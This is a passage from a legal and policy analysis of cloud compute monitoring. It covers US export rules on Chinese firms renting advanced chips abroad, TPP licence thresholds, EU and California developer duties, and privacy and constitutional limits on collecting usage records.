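Each US provider would have had to put its identity checks in writing, collect the details listed in the 2021 order, and find out who ultimately owned a corporate customer. It would also have had to keep the records for two years after an account closed and certify its compliance to Commerce every year. The proposal set no minimum size, so the checks would have covered even a foreigner who rented one small server. Commerce could have exempted a provider that ran its own programme to deter abuse.

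The duty to report training was narrower. A provider would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run after it occurred, or after gaining "knowledge" of it. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the customer's security practices, including how the customer protected the finished model. The provider could have supplied most of this from its account and billing records, but it would have had to ask the customer about security.

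"Knowledge" has a broad meaning in US export law, and Commerce used that meaning in its proposal. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider would not have had to inspect every workload, but it could hardly have claimed not to know about a foreign customer that kept 100,000 connected H100s busy for three months.

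This standard is stricter for providers that measure more. CoreWeave collects readings from every GPU in its managed clusters, so it would struggle to deny knowing about a large training run. A landlord with only an electricity meter could deny it more easily. The wording on deliberate avoidance limits the advantage of measuring less, but a provider that had ordinary business reasons for never collecting detailed readings isn't clearly avoiding anything.

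Foreign resellers would have had to check their own customers and report training runs to the US provider, which would have passed the reports to Commerce. The provider would have had to stop supplying a reseller that didn't comply. This was a sensible approach, because the provider's invoices name the reseller rather than the customer using the computing power.

AGORA still listed the proposal as "not yet enacted" in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on training, but he had left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity checks without the reporting requirement.

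### Chinese companies renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips that export controls barred them from buying because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had concluded in January 2009 that they did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Lennart Heim explained the problem in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* by pointing out that a buyer has to possess a missile to use it, while anyone with a connection can use a chip remotely from another country.

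BIS narrowed the gap slightly in May 2025. It warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a customer from China or another embargoed country was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, though few customers would disclose such a purpose.

The best-known case concerns Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, on Nvidia chips that included Blackwell, the GB300's generation. BIS confirmed to The Information that it was formally investigating whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting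 access to advanced American chips.

The legal question was whether Moonshot had bought or rented the chips. Buying Blackwell chips was illegal for a Chinese company, but renting them apparently was not, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Kratsios's statement mentions both acquiring servers and using chips in Thailand. An operator that had rented machines to Moonshot would have the contract and know the number of chips and the dates. If Moonshot owned the servers and leased only floor space and power, the data center's owner might know little beyond how much electricity they used.

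US officials also suspected companies outside China of passing on hardware. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Cloud providers' usage records would not help in such a case, because they don't include chips shipped elsewhere.

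CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) describes guidance in which BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to a third country. Exporters therefore have to trace a buyer's parent company before shipping, as Mondaq points out. The guidance covers purchases and leaves the rental question for a later rule.

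### The rule of November 2026

BIS released that rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, so BIS could put it into force first and take comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it instead of BIS, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

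In that title, "super intelligence" is the new official name that an executive order gave ordinary AI. The text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also uses "SI" where earlier rules used "AI".

The rule covers customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China (which here includes Hong Kong), Iran and North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered, but a start-up based in Singapore and owned by a Chinese citizen generally would not be.

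A company may need a licence at three points:

- An exporter needs one before shipping advanced chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will give such a customer a significant amount of computing power.
- An operator that already has the chips needs one if it later starts to supply such a customer on that scale, even if it was not involved in the original export.
- An operator that was already doing so when the rule appeared has 90 days to obtain one, or until 17 February 2027, if it wants to continue.

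BIS will decide applications case by case. An operator that misses the 90-day deadline may "face future export restrictions", which is a serious threat mainly to companies that expect to buy more Nvidia chips.

The rule also applies to other products that contain the chip. Export law often exempts foreign-made goods with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this exemption doesn't apply here. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by using a server assembled in Taiwan.

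But the rule regulates exports and transfers of chips abroad, so it appears not to apply to chips that stay in the United States. If so, it would not cover a Chinese company that rents from a data centre in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that rental, since it applied to US providers wherever their machines were.

A second licence requirement depends on location rather than the final user. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). In the same rule, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January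 2025 but that was never enforced.

### How much computing power is "significant"

The rule measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), a unit from earlier chip controls. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A customer's access is significant if the chips total more than 12,000,000 TPP.

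For the H100, the calculation is:

- 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second × 8 bits = about 15,800 TPP
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. The H100 has the same TPP in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, because it runs half as fast on numbers twice as long. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats that made the 10^20 trigger in Biden's order hard to apply.

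This threshold is far lower than Biden's 10^26 operations, which 760 H100s would take more than 12 years to reach at 34 percent utilisation. In 90 days they would do about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's threshold. Seferis and Fist's rate limit would flag a customer only at 3,100 H100s, about four times as many. So the rule covers many customers who are nowhere near training a frontier model.

TPP measures chips' peak performance, so the operator doesn't need to know how hard the customer used them. It also doesn't depend on time, so 800 H100s have the same total whether a customer rents them for a week or a year. Because the rule covers running models as well as training them, the operator doesn't have to tell the two apart, which is difficult. To account for most customers' compute, the operator only has to multiply the number of chips by a figure from a data sheet.

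The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That could describe much of a large public cloud. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies with several sites check whether theirs count as linked and consider serving Chinese customers separately from everyone else. The rule does not add together usage at unlinked sites and has no system for combining the records of unrelated operators, so it only partly addresses compute structuring.

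The published descriptions also leave unclear whether an operator should add together the computing power of several Chinese customers in one building. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, while Morrison Foerster's description refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s, neither exceeds the threshold alone, but together they have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would add them up, and would certainly do so for subsidiaries of the same parent.

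### What an operator has to find out

Suppose a fictional operator in Thailand, Delta Compute, rents 500 H100s to a Singapore start-up. The start-up has no Chinese parent, so Delta doesn't need a licence. A year later, a company in Shenzhen buys the start-up. Delta is now serving a covered customer, but the 500 chips total 7.9 million TPP, which is still below the threshold. The start-up then asks for 300 more H100s at Delta's second site, which shares workloads with the first. That would bring the total to 12.7 million TPP, which is above the threshold, so Delta needs a licence before it agrees.

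Delta's reservation system would show the number of chips, and its network plans would show the link between its sites. Delta would have much more trouble learning about the takeover. An identity check on the day the account opened would have come too early to catch it, and the start-up's name, bank account and sign-in addresses might all have stayed the same since. Delta therefore has to ask about ownership again, at least whenever a large customer expands.

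The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so an operator that sells through resellers has to ask them who their customers are. It applies the same export-law standard of "knowledge" that Commerce borrowed for the 2024 proposal. An operator takes a risk if it asks no questions when a newly formed reseller with no visible customers orders 2,000 accelerators.

An operator has to know what the machines are doing in only one case, the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media. BIS does not consider these systems a comparable threat to national security. But Alibaba and ByteDance run enormous recommender systems and also train large language models, and both kinds of work can use the same chips.

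The published classifiers don't solve this problem, because they separate training from inference and a recommender system involves both. Recommenders probably have a recognisable pattern, because they typically look up entries in very large tables and do less arithmetic with each number than language models do. Someone would have to test that on recordings of real recommenders. Until then, an operator could ask the customer to declare its use in writing, limit the contract to that use and look for readings that don't fit. These steps wouldn't rule out a customer switching to another kind of work for a few weeks.

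Export regulations generally require companies to keep the documents of a controlled transaction, such as contracts, invoices and correspondence, for five years, and the November rule amends that part of the regulations. Those documents would show who rented how many chips, but not what the customer ran. Hardware readings don't obviously count as transaction documents, but an operator that relied on the recommender exemption would be wise to keep some anyway, since many systems delete them within months.

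BIS will therefore learn about large Chinese rentals mainly from licence applications, before the work begins. It won't automatically learn how many operations the customer ran or whether they trained a model.

### Two bills in Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give the Commerce Department clear authority to control remote access to chips as well as their export. It was still a proposal when Tom's Hardware discussed the Moonshot case that summer, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 if the Senate hasn't passed it.

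The November rule makes the bill less urgent but doesn't replace it. BIS had to regulate rentals indirectly, through the licence for the chip, and its 2009 and 2014 opinions are still an awkward precedent. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier Chinese rentals "significant but contestable". A statute would put BIS in a stronger position if an operator challenged it in court, and could also cover data centres inside the United States.

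The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let providers make voluntary reports. This could help a provider that suspects a customer but is unsure whether it may share what it knows. But providers are least likely to voluntarily report their most profitable customers, so voluntary reports would be a poor way to count large training runs.

### Rules on developers in Europe, and on networks in China

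The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty has applied since August 2025. The Act confusingly calls the developer a "provider", but it places no corresponding duty on the cloud companies that rent out the machines.

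The developer can produce a better estimate than its cloud company could, but the Commission depends on the developer to come forward. The duty also applies only to models that the developer offers in the EU. A company could train a very large model in a European data centre for use only outside the EU, and it would not have to tell the Commission under this provision.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers and required operators of clusters above 10^20 operations per second to check certain customers. If a customer wanted enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to promptly shut down the machines the customer was using. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed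 the bill. SB 53, which California adopted a year later, places its safety duties on developers.

China regulates network companies more heavily in general, but it doesn't set compute thresholds. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months and to verify users' real identities for several kinds of service, so the state can probably find out who was using a Chinese cloud. The logs wouldn't necessarily include GPU readings. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, not to those that rent out machines.

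### Compliance costs and foreign customers

The main argument for these duties is that limits on chip sales achieve little if a Chinese developer can rent the same chips abroad. Better records would also make accusations easier to check. In the Moonshot case, the public evidence consists of a statement from a White House official and accounts from unnamed people. A Thai operator's invoices could have shown within a day who rented the machines and for how long.

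The cost of the checks depends mainly on how many customers they cover. Under the 2024 proposal, checking a foreign customer who spent $10 could easily have cost more than the sale. The cost is much easier to justify under the November rule. A customer renting 760 H100s at $2 an hour per chip would pay about $1.1 million a month. If an operator spent $20,000 tracing that customer's owners, the expense would be less than 2 percent of the first month's bill.

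That calculation leaves out the work of investigating every customer of that size, wherever it seems to come from. An operator has to do this because it can't know in advance which customers have a Chinese parent. The calculation also leaves out the business an operator may lose while BIS considers a licence application, since a developer that needs chips next month may go to someone else. Larger operators may also pay to separate their sites, as Morrison Foerster suggest, and so lose some of the efficiency of a shared pool.

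A more serious objection to the 2024 proposal is that US providers could have lost foreign business, because the rule would have bound only them and their resellers. A customer in Brazil or Germany who didn't want to hand over an identity number to comply with a US rule could have chosen a European or Chinese cloud.

The November rule applies to cloud companies of any nationality if they use the covered chips. A Malaysian operator with Nvidia accelerators has the same duty as an American one, so a Chinese customer gains nothing by switching between them. In the five countries with the new location requirement, the rule favours American companies. Amazon could receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor would need one.

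Customers and governments can still respond by choosing chips that the United States doesn't control. Egan and Heim expected a complete ban to push China to build its own capacity, and a strict licensing policy could do the same. Similar protests have worked before. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 amid complaints from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The amount of business lost to the November rule will depend on how many licences BIS grants, and the rule had been in force for only about two weeks by early December.

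### Would the rules make much difference?

The United States has also made it easier for China to buy chips, which is awkward for supporters of the November rule. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it judges applications to sell certain chips to China (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exports can be up to half as large as sales to American industry. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the US policy institute IAPS, estimates that this would allow exports of about 890,000 GPUs, mainly Nvidia's H200, if BIS approves the applications.

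An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100. China could therefore buy more than 1,000 times as much computing power as a single Chinese company may rent abroad without a licence. It seems backwards to limit rentals more tightly than sales, because rented computing power is easier to withdraw than chips already sold. IAPS warns that once the chips are in China, "end-user access and end uses cannot be feasibly controlled".

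A defender of the rule could reply that the two policies are consistent in letting BIS decide case by case, and that rentals offer newer chips than the H200, such as those Moonshot allegedly used. The second point is only partly convincing, because the rental threshold also counts older chips. If BIS wanted to protect the lead in the newest hardware, it could have set a lower limit for Blackwell and a higher one for the H100.

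The other reason for doubt is that a customer can evade the rules by lying about who owns it. But lying now carries new risks. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent openly, and an operator could truthfully say it had broken no rule. Now a false answer on a form is evidence of intent, and an operator that ignores warning signs may lose its supply of chips.

The rule is likely to work best against operators that have a reputation to protect and need more American hardware, and worst against companies set up for a single deal. It will probably reduce open rentals by well-known Chinese developers, but the total computing power available to them depends at least as much on chip sales and on what China can produce itself as on the rule.

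The November rule is a weaker way to monitor AI training than the rule Commerce proposed in 2024. It does not give the government a count of operations or notice that a training run has begun, and it does not cover developers outside the listed countries. But its threshold is easier to apply, and operators already have most of the data.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is watched | Trigger | Data needed | Status in early December 2026 |
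|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Foreign customers of US providers | Opening or holding an account | Identity, payment, contact details, internet addresses | Still the basis for identity checks, but dependent on Commerce's rules |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Developers, owners of large clusters, and foreign customers training large models | 10^26 operations for a model; 10^20 per second for a cluster; both for a foreign customer's run | Total operations, peak speed, network speed, identity | Revoked January 2025 |
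| Commerce proposal (January 2024) | Foreign customers of US providers and their resellers | Any account for identity checks; "knowledge" of a large training run for reports | Identity, owners, operations, dates, chip type, security practices | Not final as of March 2025; basis for the training reports revoked |
| November 2026 rule, data-centre licence | Companies with headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country | More than 12,000,000 TPP in one data centre or several linked ones | Ultimate parent, chip type and number, links between sites; type of work for the recommender exemption | In force since 19 November 2026; existing suppliers have 90 days |
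| November 2026 rule, five countries | Recipients of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Export or transfer of the chips | Recipient, headquarters, destination; monthly reports for the US exemption | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Foreign users of controlled chips | Remote access that Commerce decides to control | Depends on later rules | Passed the House in January 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless enacted |
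| Cloud Security Act | Providers' customers | A provider's own decision to report | No compulsory data | Proposed June 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | 10^25 operations for training | The developer's own estimate | Duty to notify in force since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Developers, and customers of large clusters | Enough computing power to train a covered model | Identity, business purpose, intended training | Vetoed in 2024 |
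| China's Cybersecurity Law | Users of network services | Use of a covered service, whatever the amount of compute | Real identity, network logs for at least six months | In force since 2017 |

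## Privacy, trade secrets and constitutional limits

The records that a provider needs for monitoring contain no code or training data, but some of them would be very valuable to a competitor. Customers therefore want limits on who sees them, and the law sometimes requires such limits. American law gives invoices much weaker protection than encrypted files. A Supreme Court decision of June 2026 has made it less clear where detailed hardware readings fall between the two.

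### What a rival could learn from usage data

The main job of the fictional Example Labs used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. A competitor that saw only this figure could estimate the size of the model. With the usual six operations per parameter per token, and an old rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the calculation is:

- operations = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²
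- parameters = √(3.5 × 10^24 ÷ 120) = about 170 billion

Many developers now train smaller models on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same total would mean a model of about 54 billion parameters. Traffic records could narrow the range. If Example Labs regularly saved 200-gigabyte copies of its model at two bytes per parameter, the model would have 100 billion parameters, or fewer if the copies also included the optimizer's working values.

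The date a training run ends may be more useful to a rival than the run's size. Developers usually spend some time testing and adjusting a model before they release it, so a rival that knew the date could guess when the product would appear and bring its own launch forward. Repeated stops and restarts suggest technical trouble. Reservations for next year show how fast a company expects to grow, and the traffic of a public service shows roughly how busy it is. Flow records show which addresses a customer exchanges data with, which can reveal its other cloud suppliers.

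Older and coarser figures are less sensitive. Competitors would learn little from a yearly total, because Anthropic disclosed its main computing commitments when it filed to sell shares, and Epoch AI estimates the leading developers' fleets from outside. They would learn much more from a notice that a large run began last Tuesday, but a regulator would also find early notice most useful.

### Providers that compete with their customers

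Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX supply Anthropic and also compete with it. An employee of one of these suppliers who knew when a developer's training run would finish could use that knowledge to set prices, negotiate over scarce capacity or plan a competing product.

A monitoring rule would make this conflict worse. A provider's employees might have to ask about the purpose of a customer's work, and they could see in a shared register what the customer does at other providers.

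A provider could assign the monitoring to compliance staff who have no contact with its AI division, log each time they open a record, and let an outside auditor inspect the log. Banks use similar barriers between departments. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids companies designated as "gatekeepers" from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers. The Act can cover cloud computing, but only services the European Commission has designated.

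### What the contracts promise

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a legal analysis in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, compares what the three largest cloud providers promise about customer data. Amazon says it will not access or use customer content without consent, and will disclose it only to comply with the law or a binding government order. Microsoft denies its staff access by default, and says it builds no backdoors and gives no government its encryption keys. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three offer encryption and confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the provider even while a chip is processing it.

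Cloud providers make their strongest promises about customers' content. They can't promise to ignore usage data, because they need it for billing. Large customers can negotiate confidentiality clauses, such as the one that restricts the statistics CoreWeave may compile, but these clauses commonly allow any disclosure the law requires. A contract is therefore more likely to prevent a voluntary report than a compulsory one.

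The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts voluntary reports too. It generally bars companies that sell storage or computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government, with exceptions such as consent and emergencies. This helps explain why the Cloud Security Act, the June 2026 bill, would expressly permit voluntary reports. An agency rule requiring providers to report routinely might also need an exception from Congress, since an agency can't override a statute.

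The same Act sets out what investigators need to compel disclosure. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. Investigators need a court order for most other records, probably including hardware readings, and generally a warrant for content.

### When a provider's check becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause to believe the evidence is in the place they want to search. The amendment doesn't apply to private companies acting on their own, but a court may treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the government.

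Lu starts with this question and takes her precedents from cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online companies to report such material when they find it, but not to look for it. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies that scan customers' files act as private parties. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning.

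By the same reasoning, Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024 would not have made providers government agents, because it did not require them to search for training runs. She thinks the result could be different if a law required providers to inspect training data or models, since they are not known to do so now and it would be hard to argue that they were acting on their own initiative.

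A rule requiring providers to run a workload classifier would fall between these cases. Providers already collect much of the data for billing and maintenance, but few would classify every customer's work without being told to. If a court found that the provider was acting for the government, it would still have to decide whether the readings were private.

Automatic alarms also raise a question about warrants. The government may normally repeat a private search without a warrant, but it needs one to go further. Regional appeals courts disagree about whether officials go further when they open a file that software flagged but no employee opened. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that they do, while the Fifth and Sixth have held that they do not. Lu concludes that a provider should review flagged training runs itself, but for its own business reasons. That is difficult when a statute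 is the reason for the review.

### Invoices and encrypted files

A government search occurs when officials intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A customer that encrypts its files clearly expects privacy, but Lu found that courts had not settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data stored in the cloud.

Those who say it is reasonable to expect privacy in encrypted data compare encryption to a locked briefcase, which the police can't normally open without a warrant. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which has never stopped the police from working out what a text means. His critics answer that a good encryption key can't be guessed, whereas anyone can learn a language. Lu sides with the critics, partly because the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data.

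The third-party doctrine may leave invoices without constitutional privacy protection. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials, and lower courts have extended it to internet addresses and the "to" and "from" lines of emails. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way, since providers keep them for routine business purposes, but she expects encrypted content to remain protected.

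Providers might try to get round the problem by asking for consent in their terms of service. Courts are divided on whether that works:

- A federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to a scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting terms that let Microsoft access them to enforce its rules.
- The Sixth Circuit held that an internet company's right to access emails did not end the customer's expectation of privacy.
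- A New York federal court took a middle position. It found consent only where the policy made clear that the company would actively help law enforcement, and not where it mentioned the police in passing.

AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all say in their terms that customers control their data, and none says that it will monitor content for the police. Lu therefore doubts that the terms amount to consent. She also notes that consent has to be voluntary and that most people scroll past the terms. This second objection is weak for frontier developers, because their lawyers negotiate their cloud contracts. If such a contract plainly allowed the provider to report total operations to a regulator, the developer would have trouble denying that it agreed.

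### *Chatrie v. United States*

Lu wrote before the US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case began with the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 users, then more data for nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

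The Supreme Court ruled six to three that obtaining a man's location data from Google was a search, even though the data covered only about two hours. Justice Kagan wrote for five of the six. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court.

The government argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by letting Google record his movements. The majority disagreed for the two reasons the Court had given in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone records. Location data reveals far more than cheques or dialled numbers, and phone users don't really "share" it, because it comes from ordinary use of a phone, which they can hardly live without. The majority added that people use Google's location record as a personal journal, and compared it to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even on Google's servers.

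The Supreme Court did not address records of computing use. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) points out that *Smith* and *Miller* are still good law, but the law firm expects courts to apply them to fewer kinds of digital record. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, goes further in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?* (2026), saying that the decision dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine and that parts of the older cases are probably no longer valid.

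Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, read the decision as making protection depend on whether the data is highly sensitive and whether the customer shared it so that the company could use it. A cloud invoice has a weak claim to protection on both counts. It reveals a company's spending, not anyone's private life, and the customer expects the provider to count chip-hours and charge for them. Code, training data and model files have a much stronger claim on the second count, because the customer only wants the provider to store and process them.

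It is less clear whether hardware readings are protected. A provider collects them to maintain its machines, which makes them resemble bank records. But CoreWeave's customers also check them on a dashboard to run their own work, somewhat as Google's users consulted their travel history. Job logs include names the customer chose, so they are even closer to the customer's own papers. A court could still distinguish both from the data in *Chatrie* because neither shows where a person has been, such as a doctor's office. Billing totals are probably still unprotected, but the case for protecting second-by-second readings is stronger than it was before June.

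If a court did protect the readings, the government couldn't avoid that protection by asking for fewer of them. The majority in *Chatrie* rejected a grace period for short requests, so a rule that collected one hour of readings a month would need the same justification as one that collected them all.

Contract wording could matter too. Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, would ask whether the records were Chatrie's property. He noted that Google's agreement called the data "your" information and let users edit, export and delete it. Cloud customers generally can't edit the provider's meter readings, but a developer could negotiate a clause making its detailed telemetry the developer's property. Justice Alito, in dissent, wrote that even a person's Amazon purchases fall squarely within the third-party doctrine, and warned that the majority's reasoning could eventually protect those purchases.

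Foreign customers, the subject of most US proposals, have less protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment doesn't cover a search abroad of property owned by a foreigner with no substantial connection to the United States. It is less settled whether such a person can object to a search of a server in Virginia. In a passage that Solove quotes, the Court in *Carpenter* also left open how its reasoning applies to national security, the usual reason for monitoring foreign training runs.

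Providers also have rights in their own records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker. In 1974, however, the Court had upheld the law that makes banks report large cash transactions. A requirement to file routine reports with defined content is therefore easier to defend constitutionally than a power to search a provider's systems at will.

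### Reports as compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and courts have applied it to disclosures that companies are required to make. Courts are lenient when the information is purely factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is not too burdensome. Lu expects a requirement to report a customer's name, payment details, training dates and amount of compute to pass easily.

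The 2024 proposal covered large models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. A provider may be unable to judge whether a model has such capabilities, particularly if the customer encrypts everything. Lu thinks a judgement about what a model might do may not count as "purely factual", in which case courts would examine the rule more strictly.

Workload classification again involves both fact and conclusion. A provider can report as fact that a customer's readings matched its training pattern for 26 days, but the conclusion that the customer trained a model may be wrong, because classifiers make mistakes. A rule that required the readings and the classifier's score would be safer for the provider and more informative for the regulator than one that required the provider to say whether the customer had trained a model.

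Requiring providers to write software that decrypts customers' data would raise the most serious First Amendment problem. Lu argues that this would compel speech, both because courts have treated some computer code as expression and because a provider that has promised privacy would have to build something that contradicts its promise. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Lu argues that a backdoor into every account would fail that test because only a small fraction of the data could relate to a dangerous model.

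This argument is weaker than her point about factual reports. Courts distinguish expressive code from purely functional code, and a decryption tool that no outsider reads looks functional. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock a gunman's iPhone, ended without a ruling when the FBI got into the phone by other means. Compute accounting avoids this problem because it doesn't require decryption.

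### Trade secrets in government hands

Once a government has the records, it can also leak or publish them. Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* lists an article on the risk that forcing developers to publicly disclose trade secrets would violate the Constitution. The relevant clause requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under this clause, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential.

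This objection applies much less to a confidential report to a regulator than to a public register. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Neither confidentiality nor the criminal law would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the regulator's records, which would show in one place who was training what.

### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, not companies as such. It covers the names of Example Labs' directors, owners and contacts, and usually the internet addresses from which its employees sign in. A computing total, such as 3.5 × 10^24 operations, is generally not personal data when it describes a company with hundreds of employees.

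To collect personal data, a provider needs a legal basis, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must delete the data when it no longer needs it. A legal duty to report can be that basis, but only if it comes from EU or member-state law. A European cloud company that checks who owns its customers because of a US export rule needs another basis, such as its own legitimate interests. When customers store personal data on the provider's machines, the provider generally handles it on their instructions and can't search it for its own purposes.

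The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 separately protects company information if it is secret, it is valuable because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The schedule of a training run could easily qualify. The directive doesn't block disclosures that the law requires companies to make to public authorities. Under the AI Act, the authorities must keep trade secrets confidential and request only the data they strictly need.

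The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, also requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with European law. A US order for a German customer's records could therefore leave a provider with conflicting US and European obligations.

A European rule that made providers keep flow records on every customer would likely be challenged in court. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecommunications companies keep data on practically everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years. A rule limited to a few dozen very large corporate customers would interfere far less with private life and be easier to defend.

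### Ways to disclose less

| Method | What it protects | Cost in detection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only above a threshold | Smaller customers | Misses work divided into parts below the threshold | In use for EU developers' notices and US chip licences; only proposed for providers' reports on training |
| Aggregated or delayed figures | Size and timing of individual runs | Can't point to one customer, or comes too late to act | Proposed for cloud use |
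| Coded identifiers | Names, except those of the largest customers | Misses subsidiaries and resellers unless someone links them first | Proposed for cloud use |
| Access on a legal order | Customers nobody suspects | Investigators need a suspicion first, and old readings may be gone | In use |
| Confidential computing with certified facts | Code and data, and possibly exact totals | Covers only work that produces a certificate | Hiding data is in use; certifying facts about training is proposed |

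Aggregation protects confidentiality poorly when there are few customers. If a regulator published the combined use of the two largest customers in a region, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Reporting usage in broad ranges would help. A report that a run used "between 10^25 and 10^26 operations" is enough to apply the EU's threshold, but gives a rival only a vague idea of the model's size.

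Coded identifiers need a rule about who may decode them. The police in *Chatrie* began with anonymous data, but the warrant let them choose whose names to request, with no further approval from a judge. They first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the request only because Google insisted. Justice Jackson, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Sotomayor, thought this made the later stages unconstitutional. The rules for a register of compute use could avoid the problem by requiring a judge or independent official to approve each decoding and by setting the criteria in advance.

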